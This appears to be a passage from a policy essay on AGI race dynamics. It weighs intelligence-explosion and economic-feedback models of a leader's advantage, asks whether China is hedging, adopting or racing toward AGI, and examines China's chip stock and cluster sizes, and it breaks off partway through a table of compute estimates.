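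Chan and colleagues acknowledge many possible obstacles. Experiments need computing power, training data may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and a single large training run can take three months or more. They judge that productivity gains so far haven't been large enough to set off an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably getting close. Automation is moving quickly. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

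Faster progress is not enough by itself to leave a follower hopelessly behind. The shape of the growth matters too. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a standard equation for AI that improves itself,

dA/dt = kAʳ

where A is the capability of the AI, k is a constant and r measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. When r is 1, growth is exponential. A follower a fixed number of months behind then always has the same fraction of the leader's capability, so a sprint next year faces the same relative gap as a sprint today. When r is above 1, the curve becomes vertical at some finite date, and the ratio between leader and follower keeps rising until then. If r is 2 and the follower is six months behind, the leader is twice as capable six months before that date, 7 times as capable one month before it and 25 times as capable with a week or so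 to go.

Nobody expects the real curve to become vertical, since some limit will slow growth first. Ord also argues that even approaching a vertical curve is harder than recent economic models imply. It requires the time for one round of improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI to carry out the next round, to shrink towards zero. If each round takes at least some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential without approaching a vertical line. That would help followers, because the same delay would leave them fewer rounds behind. A country six months behind is two rounds behind if each round takes three months, but about 26 behind if each takes a week. Ord still thinks that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

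In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives rough numbers for a scenario that starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends 18 months later, when AI outdoes human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and the best AI at the end makes research ten times as productive as the best AI at the start does. Progress is therefore slow at first, and the second half of it takes only about three months.

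Gan's figures imply that a follower staying exactly six months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. The gap starts at about 6 percent of the distance between the two milestones and grows to about 20 percent after a year. When the leader reaches the second milestone, the follower has covered 29 percent of the distance, so the gap is 71 percent, about 12 times its initial size.

The scenario is illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the follower's starting lag from a worked example by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. A slower speed-up would produce a gentler curve, but a tenfold rise in research productivity together with growing compute is enough to produce this effect, even without an infinite explosion.

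Copying the leader may not make a late sprint fast enough either. In Gan's model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes about 11 percent of the capability gap each month. At the start, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Diffusion helps less as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to learn. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely, and longer to catch one that was still advancing.

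A follower with as much compute as the leader would do much better. Gan finds that it would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months, repeating progress that took the leader six months with less compute. Whether a sprint comes too late therefore depends partly on how much compute the follower has in reserve when it starts.

People also disagree about whether diffusion would keep up with a faster leader. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (Davidson, 2025) considers whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate through economic growth alone. Davidson thinks keeping the technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. A commenter on the post replied that leaks, spying and imitation go at the pace of the people involved, so they would not run 100 times faster just because the leader's research did. This seems right about spies and departing employees, but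 it is less convincing about understanding and reproducing what leaks, because a follower with good AI could automate much of that work too.

### When economic growth feeds the lead

A lead could also compound through the wider economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, models the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, AI adoption and computing hardware. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which these gaps widen by themselves, so that nothing the follower can feasibly do restores the balance in time to matter.

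Three feedback loops can bring this about. The first is an intelligence explosion, in which the technology gap makes itself larger. The second is what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, in which a country that uses AI widely learns from the experience, improves its AI and so finds more uses for it. In the third, a richer country buys more hardware, runs more AI on it, learns more and becomes richer again. The ordinary forces that erode a lead, such as imitation and the spread of technology, work against all three.

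A lead can grow even when technology spreads. Suppose that the gap in technology and the gap in AI use would each shrink by 20 percent a year if left alone. The flywheel still widens the lead if the strength of the link from use to technology, multiplied by the strength of the link back, is greater than 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Sytsma allows each link to range from 0 to 1, so two links of 0.25 would be enough. In practice, a flywheel soon runs short of hardware, and the lead then grows mainly because the leader can pay for more.

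Since no one knows how strong these effects are, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In each, the leader had an outside advantage for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded. An outcome counted as extreme if the income gap reached 100-fold within 20 years. The results below combine the runs with fast and slow investment.

| Length of head start | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
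|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

The gap closed in only about a fifth of runs, whatever the head start. This looks bad for the view that a follower can stay close and catch up later. But a shorter head start made the extreme outcome less common, which somewhat supports paying to stay near the frontier. The outcome in the middle column is also milder than it sounds, because the leader in those runs was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years.

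An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Nearly all the rest came from the hardware loop, and two came from the flywheel alone. According to Sytsma's shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to that gap was about 10 years with an explosion and about 14.5 years without one, though some runs with an explosion took only three.

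These percentages partly reflect the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they should not be read as probabilities. The parameter that determines whether an explosion occurs was equally likely to take any value between −0.30 and 0.50, and any positive value produces an explosion, so about 62 percent of runs were set to have one before the simulation began. Given that share, roughly 78 percent of runs with an explosion ended in a 100-fold gap, against about 5 percent of runs without one. This comparison is more informative than the totals. It suggests that the other two loops pose little danger within 20 years to a hedger who doubts that AI will greatly speed up AI research, but that a hedger who expects such a speed-up faces a large risk.

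The top of the range is a guess based on Sytsma's assumptions that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives imitation. At that value, and without the other loops, a 2-fold technological advantage would become 4-fold after about 1.4 years and 16-fold after another 1.4. This is very fast by the standards of economic history but much slower than the explosions that worry Chan and colleagues.

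The model leaves out some things that would favour the leader and others that would favour the follower. It assumes that AI can do any job a person can and never escapes control, and it includes no allies or other countries. The leader also starts ahead, or at worst tied, in technology, use and hardware. China's actual position is more mixed. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* summary notes that China's proven ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure at scale could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best models. None of the 4,000 runs represents a country that trails at the frontier but leads in deployment and infrastructure.

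### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could rescue itself after falling behind. In the simulations, the follower began to act once the leader's income was 5 times its own. The tougher of two packages of measures, which Sytsma calls full-stack denial, slowed the leader's research, made hardware shortages hold the leader back more, and reduced how much of its income it could turn into new hardware. In its strongest form, this package prevented a 100-fold gap in about 12 percent of the runs with an explosion and 93 percent of those without. The gentler package, which aimed to limit the spread of the leader's AI to other markets, prevented the gap in fewer than 1 percent of runs with an explosion and about 19 percent of those without.

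The 93 percent is less certain than the 12 percent because it comes from only about 80 runs, compared with nearly 2,000, but the difference between them is too large to be chance. Denial works on the hardware loop because it breaks the link between income and computing power. In an explosion, most of the growth comes from AI improving AI, which denial slows but doesn't stop. In the explosion runs where even the strongest denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of only 1.3 years.

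These measures resemble American export controls on chips more than a sprint. China has no comparable power over American laboratories' hardware, and a hedged follower plans to speed itself up, which Sytsma didn't simulate. The 12 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often a late sprint would succeed.

In the model, the technology gap during an explosion grows roughly in proportion to its own size. If a sprint cut the leader's advantage from 4-fold to 2-fold, the advantage would be back to 4-fold in about 1.4 years at the top of Sytsma's range. To have a lasting effect, the sprint would have to close the gap completely or change how fast it grows. Either is possible in principle at any date, but closing the gap takes a bigger effort every year. This supports the critics on the main point, since a sprint of a fixed size has a last useful date.

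A hedger can reasonably object that a 5-fold income gap is a very late point to begin. Few governments would wait until a rival was five times as rich before reacting, and a hedged follower is supposed to be watching AI itself, where signs should appear years before they do in national income. Earlier action did help in the simulations: strong denial that began while the gap was still small prevented the extreme outcome in about 25 percent of explosion runs, roughly double the rate at a 5-fold gap. Sytsma concludes that the timing of an intervention may matter more than its strength, and warns that a state that waits for definite proof may wait too long.

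Sytsma's advice to governments is nevertheless close to good hedging. Sytsma recommends tracking the strength of the feedback loops as well as the capability of the latest model, making separate plans for an explosion and for slower accumulation, and preparing options in advance so that the state can act quickly, but explicitly stops short of urging haste. A follower that already has its chips, staff and legal powers in place can start sprinting later than one that has to assemble them, especially because new data centres and chip factories take years to build.

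So the models count against a hedge in which the state waits for AGI to be announced before sprinting, though they don't show that hedging is pointless. The state has to start while the evidence is still ambiguous, which means some sprints will be false alarms. In the invented example used earlier to compare racing with hedging, suppose there are even odds that AI is decisive and a sprint works 60 percent of the time. Ten more percentage points of timely warning are then worth 12 to the hedger, and a wasted sprint loses it 120. Triggering earlier to gain those ten points would therefore be worthwhile if it added less than 20 percentage points to the chance of sprinting in a world where AI isn't decisive. The hedger could tolerate more false alarms than that if the chips bought for them were later used to serve ordinary customers, and far fewer if each false alarm set off a panic in Washington.

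## The case that China is not hedging at all

China's government may not have chosen to wait for a trigger before sprinting toward AGI, although the debate over when a follower should sprint assumes such a choice. Chinese laboratories stay within months of the frontier while officials talk mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and phones, and at least four explanations fit that pattern.

China could be hedging on purpose, or it could want AI throughout its economy and have no plan to sprint. It could also be racing already, either as fast as its chips allow or in secret. A rival government would like to know which, because China's reaction to the same news would depend on the answer. Strong evidence that AGI was near would make a hedger sprint, while a state interested only in adoption might not see why it mattered. A secret racer would already be sprinting, and a racer short of chips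 would speed up whenever it got more of them, whatever the evidence about AGI.

### What the policy documents say

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its main AI policy in August 2025 in *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It told ministries and provinces to put AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It also set targets for adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes this as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy, which overstates the target. The devices include phones, computers, cars and home appliances, so people replacing their old phones would help meet it.

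The passage on models supports research along several technical paths, new model architectures, and more efficient ways to train and run models, but it doesn't mention AGI. The State Council also asks for breakthroughs in AI chips and ultra-large computing cluster technology, and for more "patient capital", funding from investors who can wait years for a return. All of this would be useful in a sprint toward AGI, but a country that only wanted cheap, widespread AI would need most of it too.

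China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities until 2030, in March 2026. The economist Martin Chorzempa notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, that the plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. It mentions AGI in only part of one sentence. The plan encourages work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, robots and swarms of cooperating agents, and then says to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation used in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The next sentence calls for general-purpose large models and industry-specific models to advance in parallel.

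AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls the plan's mention of AGI the first in a major national document since 2023, when the Politburo, a group of top Communist Party leaders, briefly mentioned it. Neither the plan's executive summary nor the government's 2026 work report, the plan's one-year counterpart, mentions AGI. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina contributor, infers that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term interest that merits a line in a five-year plan but is not urgent enough for an annual report.

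People disagree about how much the one line on AGI in China's five-year plan matters. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argues that it carries more weight than earlier references because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the plan's priorities. The post itself takes the line's brevity, less than half a sentence in 140 pages, as a sign that the drafters didn't understand what AGI would mean. They may just as well have understood the idea and doubted that AGI was close.

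### General or general-purpose

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), in which *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". Costigan prefers "general-purpose", which describes a tool with many uses and doesn't imply that it matches human minds.

That was probably the right reading in 2023. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, points out that *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, explained the Politburo's phrase a couple of months later. Its article contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI that can do many tasks, and said the latter was still at an early stage. ChatGPT had come out only a few months before the Politburo met, and the leaders may have had chatbots in mind.

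Qian thinks this reading no longer works because the 2026 plan has a separate term, *tongyong da moxing* (通用大模型), for general-purpose large models and puts them on their own track. This seems to show that the drafters meant something beyond today's models, since China already has general-purpose models and doesn't need to explore pathways towards them. But they need not have meant a system that does most mental work better than people, let alone one that would decide the balance of power. AI Safety in China adds that "exploring pathways" implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one route.

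The plan's wording also resembles what Chinese scientists say about AGI. Many of them expect it to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. According to Qian, professor Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its surroundings, including people, act, and adjust to the results. Qian also traces the plan's pairing of general and industry-specific models to Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who in 2024 proposed merging the two as a route to AGI. The plan's mention of swarms resembles a 2025 speech on AGI by Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua.

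If officials share this picture, they may be slow to recognise a trigger for sprinting. A government that expects AGI to arrive through robots could underrate an American laboratory that automates its own research entirely in software. Qian expects that even if Beijing decided to race, it would not rush to build the kind of AGI that American laboratories have in mind.

### A policy of adoption

In September 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and independent researcher Kristy Loke published the best-known case against the idea of a Chinese race to AGI, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, in The Wire China. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers see current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They found no sign of a state effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. When Chinese models matched the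 Western frontier in 2024, the government responded by promoting AI adoption harder.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also wrote that China's leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority or target. The Five-Year Plan, released six months later, weakens that claim slightly, though an instruction to explore is much weaker than a target. Kyle Chan, who wrote the Brookings commentary on China's multiple AI races, still concluded in February 2026 that Beijing seemed not to care about a race to AGI. Chan found this puzzling because the US and Chinese governments largely agree on the stakes in quantum computing, fusion and space.

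China's domestic problems partly explain its focus on practical AI. VandeHei lists a shrinking and ageing population, youth unemployment of 19 percent and weak consumer demand. Robots and cheap AI services might help with the population and demand problems within a few years, whereas the benefits of AGI are speculative. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has contrasted China's interest in practical development with an American pursuit of AGI to answer philosophical questions. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's science and technology commission, said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

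The party also worries about its own control. China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, warned publicly in September 2026 that AI could threaten political and ideological security. Webster (2025) argues in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* that Chinese technologists have good reason not to promote AGI even if they believe in it, because the party thinks AGI might create rival sources of power. This concern helps explain why the state doesn't push for AGI. It also makes Chinese companies' silence about AGI weaker evidence of what they believe than it appears.

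Adoption doesn't explain everything in the plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, also writing for DigiChina, notes that the plan proposes exploring the construction of ultra-large computing clusters. Spreading AI through hospitals and factories takes plenty of computing power, but smaller data centres could supply much of it. Ultra-large clusters are mainly useful for training very large models, so at least some planners want China to be able to train them. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* is about right that Beijing is prioritising deployment over an exclusive focus on frontier innovation.

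### A race without enough chips

China may be racing to AGI without appearing to, because American export controls limit its access to chips. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing, and a "Skeptic". The Believer says Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could get them. Alibaba had just promised about $52 billion for computing infrastructure over three years, more than its capital spending in the previous decade. The state had also put $47 billion into a third fund for the domestic chip industry.

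The Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters. The chips went to many small data centres, and many were underused. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina that local governments rushed to build these centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone wanted them. An investor or official convinced that AGI was close would have tried to bring the chips together. The numbers are old, but the inference still seems fair for that period.

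China's policy on chip imports is harder to explain if the state is racing. Brookings reported in March 2026 that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect demand for Chinese chips. A state in a hurry would have bought as many as it could. Beijing could be preparing for a long race in which the United States might cut off supplies at any time, but then it is accepting years of slower progress now, which is hard to describe as racing.

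A shortage of chips explains some companies' conduct much better than the government's. It may also influence what researchers believe. Qian suggests that those who can't match American computing power have an incentive to favour theories of AGI in which computing power matters less and China's factories matter more. If so, asking what China would do with unlimited chips is less useful than it sounds, because cheaper chips might also change researchers' minds about how to reach AGI.

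### An undeclared race

The fullest argument that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI in earnest is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), a brief for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. Johnson's evidence begins with the national AI plan of 2017, which listed research into general AI models and theory. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to venture into AI's uncharted frontiers. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with money from the city and backing from the science ministry. By 2023, Beijing's city government was promising to explore new paths to AGI and to pool computing power for large models. Anhui province and Shanghai later started their own programmes.

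In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China must seize the initiative in AI. Johnson read this as a tacit endorsement of AGI, and wrote that the AI+ policy of that August "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". He says that frontier research and adoption support each other, so a policy devoted to adoption isn't necessarily evidence against an ambition to build AGI.

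That is true in principle, but Johnson also treats adoption targets as evidence of the ambition, so hardly any AI policy could count against it. The AI+ targets concern phones, cars and agents, and the passage on models never mentions AGI. Johnson also cites a June 2025 industry ministry meeting that called for general and industry-specific large models, and concludes that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. Qian takes nearly the same words in the Five-Year Plan to mean something other than AGI. Both writers take China's interest in AGI seriously, but they disagree about which official phrases refer to it.

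The institutes and local programmes are better evidence because they have AGI in their names and receive funding, but most look small. ChinaTalk reports that when the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, the projects aimed for data centres of 1,024 chips by 2025. The round also covered the metaverse. The local AGI plans focus on health care, city management and self-driving cars. A national competition that Johnson mentions sounds more like regional development than a secret weapons programme, since it drew over 300 teams and offered subsidies to winning projects that set up locally.

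A truly secret programme would leave less evidence than this. Webster cites Julian Gewirtz's suggestion that China may be covertly committed to reaching AGI before the United States, and mentions that the huge "Beijing Military City" complex might be meant to house a data centre for that effort. Webster offers this as a possibility and finds little public evidence that the Chinese state regards an AGI breakthrough as a serious threat in the medium term.

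In Qian's version of hidden progress, Chinese laboratories do work that Americans would recognise as a step towards self-improving AI, but they describe it in other terms. This doesn't require secrecy. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published a system that fed records of its own work back into its training and found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented the research as a contribution to the AI+ policy. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Qian doesn't accuse either of hiding anything, and automating programming benefits a company whatever it believes about AGI.

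### A deliberate hedge

Costigan comes closest to describing China as a deliberate hedger, whose officials consider AGI worth researching but refuse to stake the country's future on it. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* finds similar caution in the word "exploring" and suggests that Beijing doesn't want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. Webster recommends that the United States take much the same attitude by planning for a marathon, which is a natural hedge, and staying ready to sprint.

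Several Chinese policies would make sense as preparation for a later sprint. The Five-Year Plan continues work on a national computing network that can send jobs to underused data centres, which would go some way towards letting the government redirect chips in an emergency. The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to end dependence on foreign technology, including chips. Turning down H200 chips fits a hedge better than a race, because a hedger would care more about having a supplier that can't cut it off later than about capability this year.

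Each of these policies also has an ordinary explanation. Schaefer thinks the network exists because export controls have made chips scarce and the state wants to stop wasting them. Trivium China says semiconductors have become a "pillar industry" because robots, cars and much else depend on them.

The plan also seems to lack a trigger for a sprint. It endorses what it calls trigger-based regulation, in which officials let a technology develop and intervene once concrete risks appear, so its drafters are familiar with conditional policy. But none of the analysts who have searched it for references to AGI points to a passage that says what evidence would start a sprint or who would look for it. Supporting several lines of research at modest cost is hedging in the everyday sense, but a hedged follower also has to be ready to change course. Nobody has shown that Beijing is ready, though it could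 have a secret plan for doing so.

### What the founders say

Chinese company founders talk openly about pursuing AGI. "Our destination is AGI," says Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's Eddie Wu argues that because wages make up about half of world output, AI that could do most of what people do would create the largest industry in the world. Wu went further in September 2025, saying that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

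Johnson cites Wu's statement to show that the Party-state now sees general intelligence as attainable, but the statement is much better evidence about Alibaba, whose chief executive needs to impress investors. Qian notes that the head of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) talked about AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. Founders also disagree about AGI. Robin Li of Baidu has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

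Talk of self-improvement has become more common in 2026. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic in AI that helps build better AI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie has since called self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warned of its risks to human oversight. This looks like a race among companies, whatever the state is doing.

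Liang has had the chance to persuade the state. After DeepSeek's R1 model made headlines around the world in January 2025, Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The premier's work report that spring mentioned wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concludes that if Liang hoped for a push towards AGI, the meetings did not produce one.

### An option nobody designed

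China may have the option to sprint even if no official ever decided to create one. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai train large models because they want customers, prestige or AGI, and to do so they employ the researchers and run the clusters that a sprint would need. Investors and customers pay most of the cost. The state also pays some of it, but for reasons other than keeping the option open. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management reports in DigiChina that subsidies have cut power bills by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips.

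The Chinese state plans electricity, data centres and the supply of graduates, guarantees some demand for Chinese chips, and lets companies compete. In the words of an official slogan, the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls this arrangement "managed pluralism".

An accidental option is cheap, but it may be worth less than a planned one. In the invented example used earlier to compare racing with hedging, the hedger paid 15 to keep its option, with even odds that AI was decisive and a 60 percent chance that a sprint would work. Getting the option free saves that 15. But the saving disappears if the chance of timely warning falls by 12.5 percentage points because nobody is watching for signs that AI is decisive. Even with certain warning, the saving disappears if poor preparation lowers the sprint's chance of success by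 5 points.

Losses of that size seem quite likely. Companies choose their equipment, staff and research to suit their own businesses, and some may give up frontier models when money runs short. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, 01.AI, had already pulled back from them by early 2025. Laboratories that publish their models' weights also share their progress with the rivals China would be sprinting against. A government that had never seen these companies as an option might not think of using them until the reason to sprint was obvious to everybody.

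On the other hand, the companies' engineers follow American models closely, and Liang, at least, has met Xi in person. Even a government without a plan could learn quickly that AGI was near if it listened to the companies, but it would then have to improvise the sprint.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations predict different conduct in five areas that outsiders can at least partly observe.

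| Area | Deliberate hedge | Adoption only | Race short of chips | Undeclared race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State funding | Moderate, across several research paths, with capacity in reserve | Mostly for applications and users | As much as possible for chips and large clusters | Large sums for AGI under other names |
| Chip allocation | Ordinary work now, with a way to reassign chips fast | Spread among many users | Best chips go to the top laboratories, and imports are welcome | Best chips go to a few closed sites |
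| Secrecy | Open now, ready to close | Open, to win users | Laboratories guard their best methods | Leading researchers stop publishing |
| Consolidation of laboratories | Separate, with plans to combine them | Many competitors | Mergers to pool scarce chips | Key staff move to state projects |
| Reaction to breakthroughs | Fresh assessment, then a sprint if the evidence is strong | More adoption | A rush to match them, as far as chips allow | Little visible change |

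China's state funding for AI looks mostly aimed at adoption. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced about $140 billion of support for AI over five years, but spread it over chips, data, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. That is about $28 billion a year, while the American Stargate project alone planned to spend $100 billion a year on computing power. The interest in ultra-large clusters is some evidence of hedging. Large sums may be hidden elsewhere, but nobody has produced evidence of them.

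China's chip policy is evidence against both kinds of race. Beijing has limited imports of better foreign chips, and Chinese leaders have pressed laboratories to use domestic hardware, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. A state that was racing would probably have exempted its best laboratories from these measures. The national computing network is equally consistent with a hedge and with an adoption policy.

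The open release of Chinese models is the clearest evidence against an undeclared race, at least one run through the well-known companies. Xi promoted open-source AI in person at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 (AsiaOne, *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*, 2026), and Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model the same summer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that China's rules give it no power to recall copies held abroad. A government that thought these models might soon be decisive would be unlikely to let companies give them away. Beijing could still change its mind, though, and Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan doesn't stop Alibaba or anyone else from keeping models closed.

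The state has not merged its laboratories either. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, finds that the plan instead gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes, partners and spending on state-funded projects. A hedger could leave laboratories separate until a sprint began, so this is mainly evidence against the two racing explanations.

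The government's reaction to R1 also favours adoption. R1 was the largest Chinese breakthrough of the period, and within eight months the state followed it with meetings, a Politburo study session and the AI+ targets. Official language has since become more alarmed. In November 2026 the party's theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion might threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*), but a warning in a journal does not commit the government to anything.

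The goal of spreading AI use through the economy best explains the Chinese state's conduct, while a race toward AGI with too few chips best explains that of several companies. The state could still be hedging deliberately, because until something triggered a sprint toward AGI, a patient hedger would behave much like a state that only wanted adoption. The best evidence of a hedge would be a standing plan to reassign chips and researchers, but a government would likely keep such a plan secret.

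## Could a follower gather enough computing power in time?

A standing plan to reassign chips would help China little if it had too few of them. Whether it could gather enough computing power in time depends on how many chips it owns, how many it could connect for a single training run, and how many more it could make, buy or rent after deciding to sprint. China owns a respectable number of chips, but its largest data centres are small by American standards and its factories add new chips slowly.

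Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the speed of an H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began selling in 2022. The Ascend 910C, made by China's largest AI chip designer, Huawei, counts as 0.76 of a unit, and Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5. These figures compare rated speeds. In practice, the 910C probably performs worse relative to Nvidia's chips, because Huawei's software is less mature.

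### How many chips China has

China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 of them, roughly a third. The smuggled number could plausibly be between 290,000 and 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The national total could therefore be between 1.5 million and 2.8 million.

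A rough check gives a similar answer. Trivium China (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia has 277 exaflops of AI computing power, about 17 percent of the national total. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.) The national total is therefore about 1,630 exaflops. If these are 16-bit operations, the usual Chinese measure, that matches the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s.

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That would bring China's total to around 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, not counting chips from other Chinese chipmakers, legal imports or new smuggling.

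The United States has far more AI computing power than China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the world's new capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Nvidia will produce some 23 million H100-equivalents this year, about 25 times Huawei's output. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, as much as China had accumulated by the end of 2025.

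However, national totals exaggerate the gap between a Chinese sprint and any one American company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that much of the world's AI computing power goes to smaller developers, image and video generation, recommender systems and other work. The 660,000 smuggled units alone were comparable to everything Elon Musk's xAI had at the end of 2025. If Beijing could put most of China's chips behind one project, that project would be large even by American standards.

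### How many chips could work on one model

When chips train a model together, each processes a share of the data at every step, and they must combine their results before starting the next one. A slow chip or connection holds up the rest, which is why the leading American companies put hundreds of thousands of similar chips on one site.

China's sites are much smaller. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the power supply of Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and infers the likely chips from Huawei's sales. It puts the campus's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (about 1.1 million).

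Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One, which ByteDance may own and use, has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). The other is Huawei's campus at Wuhu. The three sites together have perhaps 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of Colossus 2's total.

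Most of China's other chips are scattered. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) counts 633 large data centres and 60 specialised AI computing centres in China in 2023. To use many of these centres for one training run, the state would have to overcome the differences between their chips and the distances between the sites.

If engineers pair each Ascend 910C with an H100 and give both chips the same amount of work, the H100 has to wait for the slower 910C, and the pair loses 14 percent of its combined speed. Pairing the 910C with a B200 loses 53 percent. Giving the faster chip more work avoids most of this loss in principle, but requires software that runs well on both chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented.

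Distance between sites can also slow a training run, because the sites have to exchange updates to the model. A model with a trillion parameters produces about 2 terabytes of updates at each step, which take 16 seconds to send over a dedicated line carrying one terabit a second. If the step itself takes 20 seconds, exchanging updates after every step nearly doubles the length of the run. Engineers can instead let each site work alone for 50 steps before exchanging updates, which cuts the delay to under 2 percent of the computing time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model improves less for the same amount of computation.

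Chinese engineers have reported progress on large domestic clusters and long-distance links. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, from the data centre contractor Introl, relays a claim that a test network joining 40 cities achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure depends heavily on the task and is unlikely to hold for a very large training run on several kinds of chip.

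The estimate below starts from 2.8 million H100-equivalents and applies each loss in turn. The percentages are assumptions, and the two speed losses are relative to a single site with uniform chips.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the state can take from commercial use | 30% | 50% | 75% |
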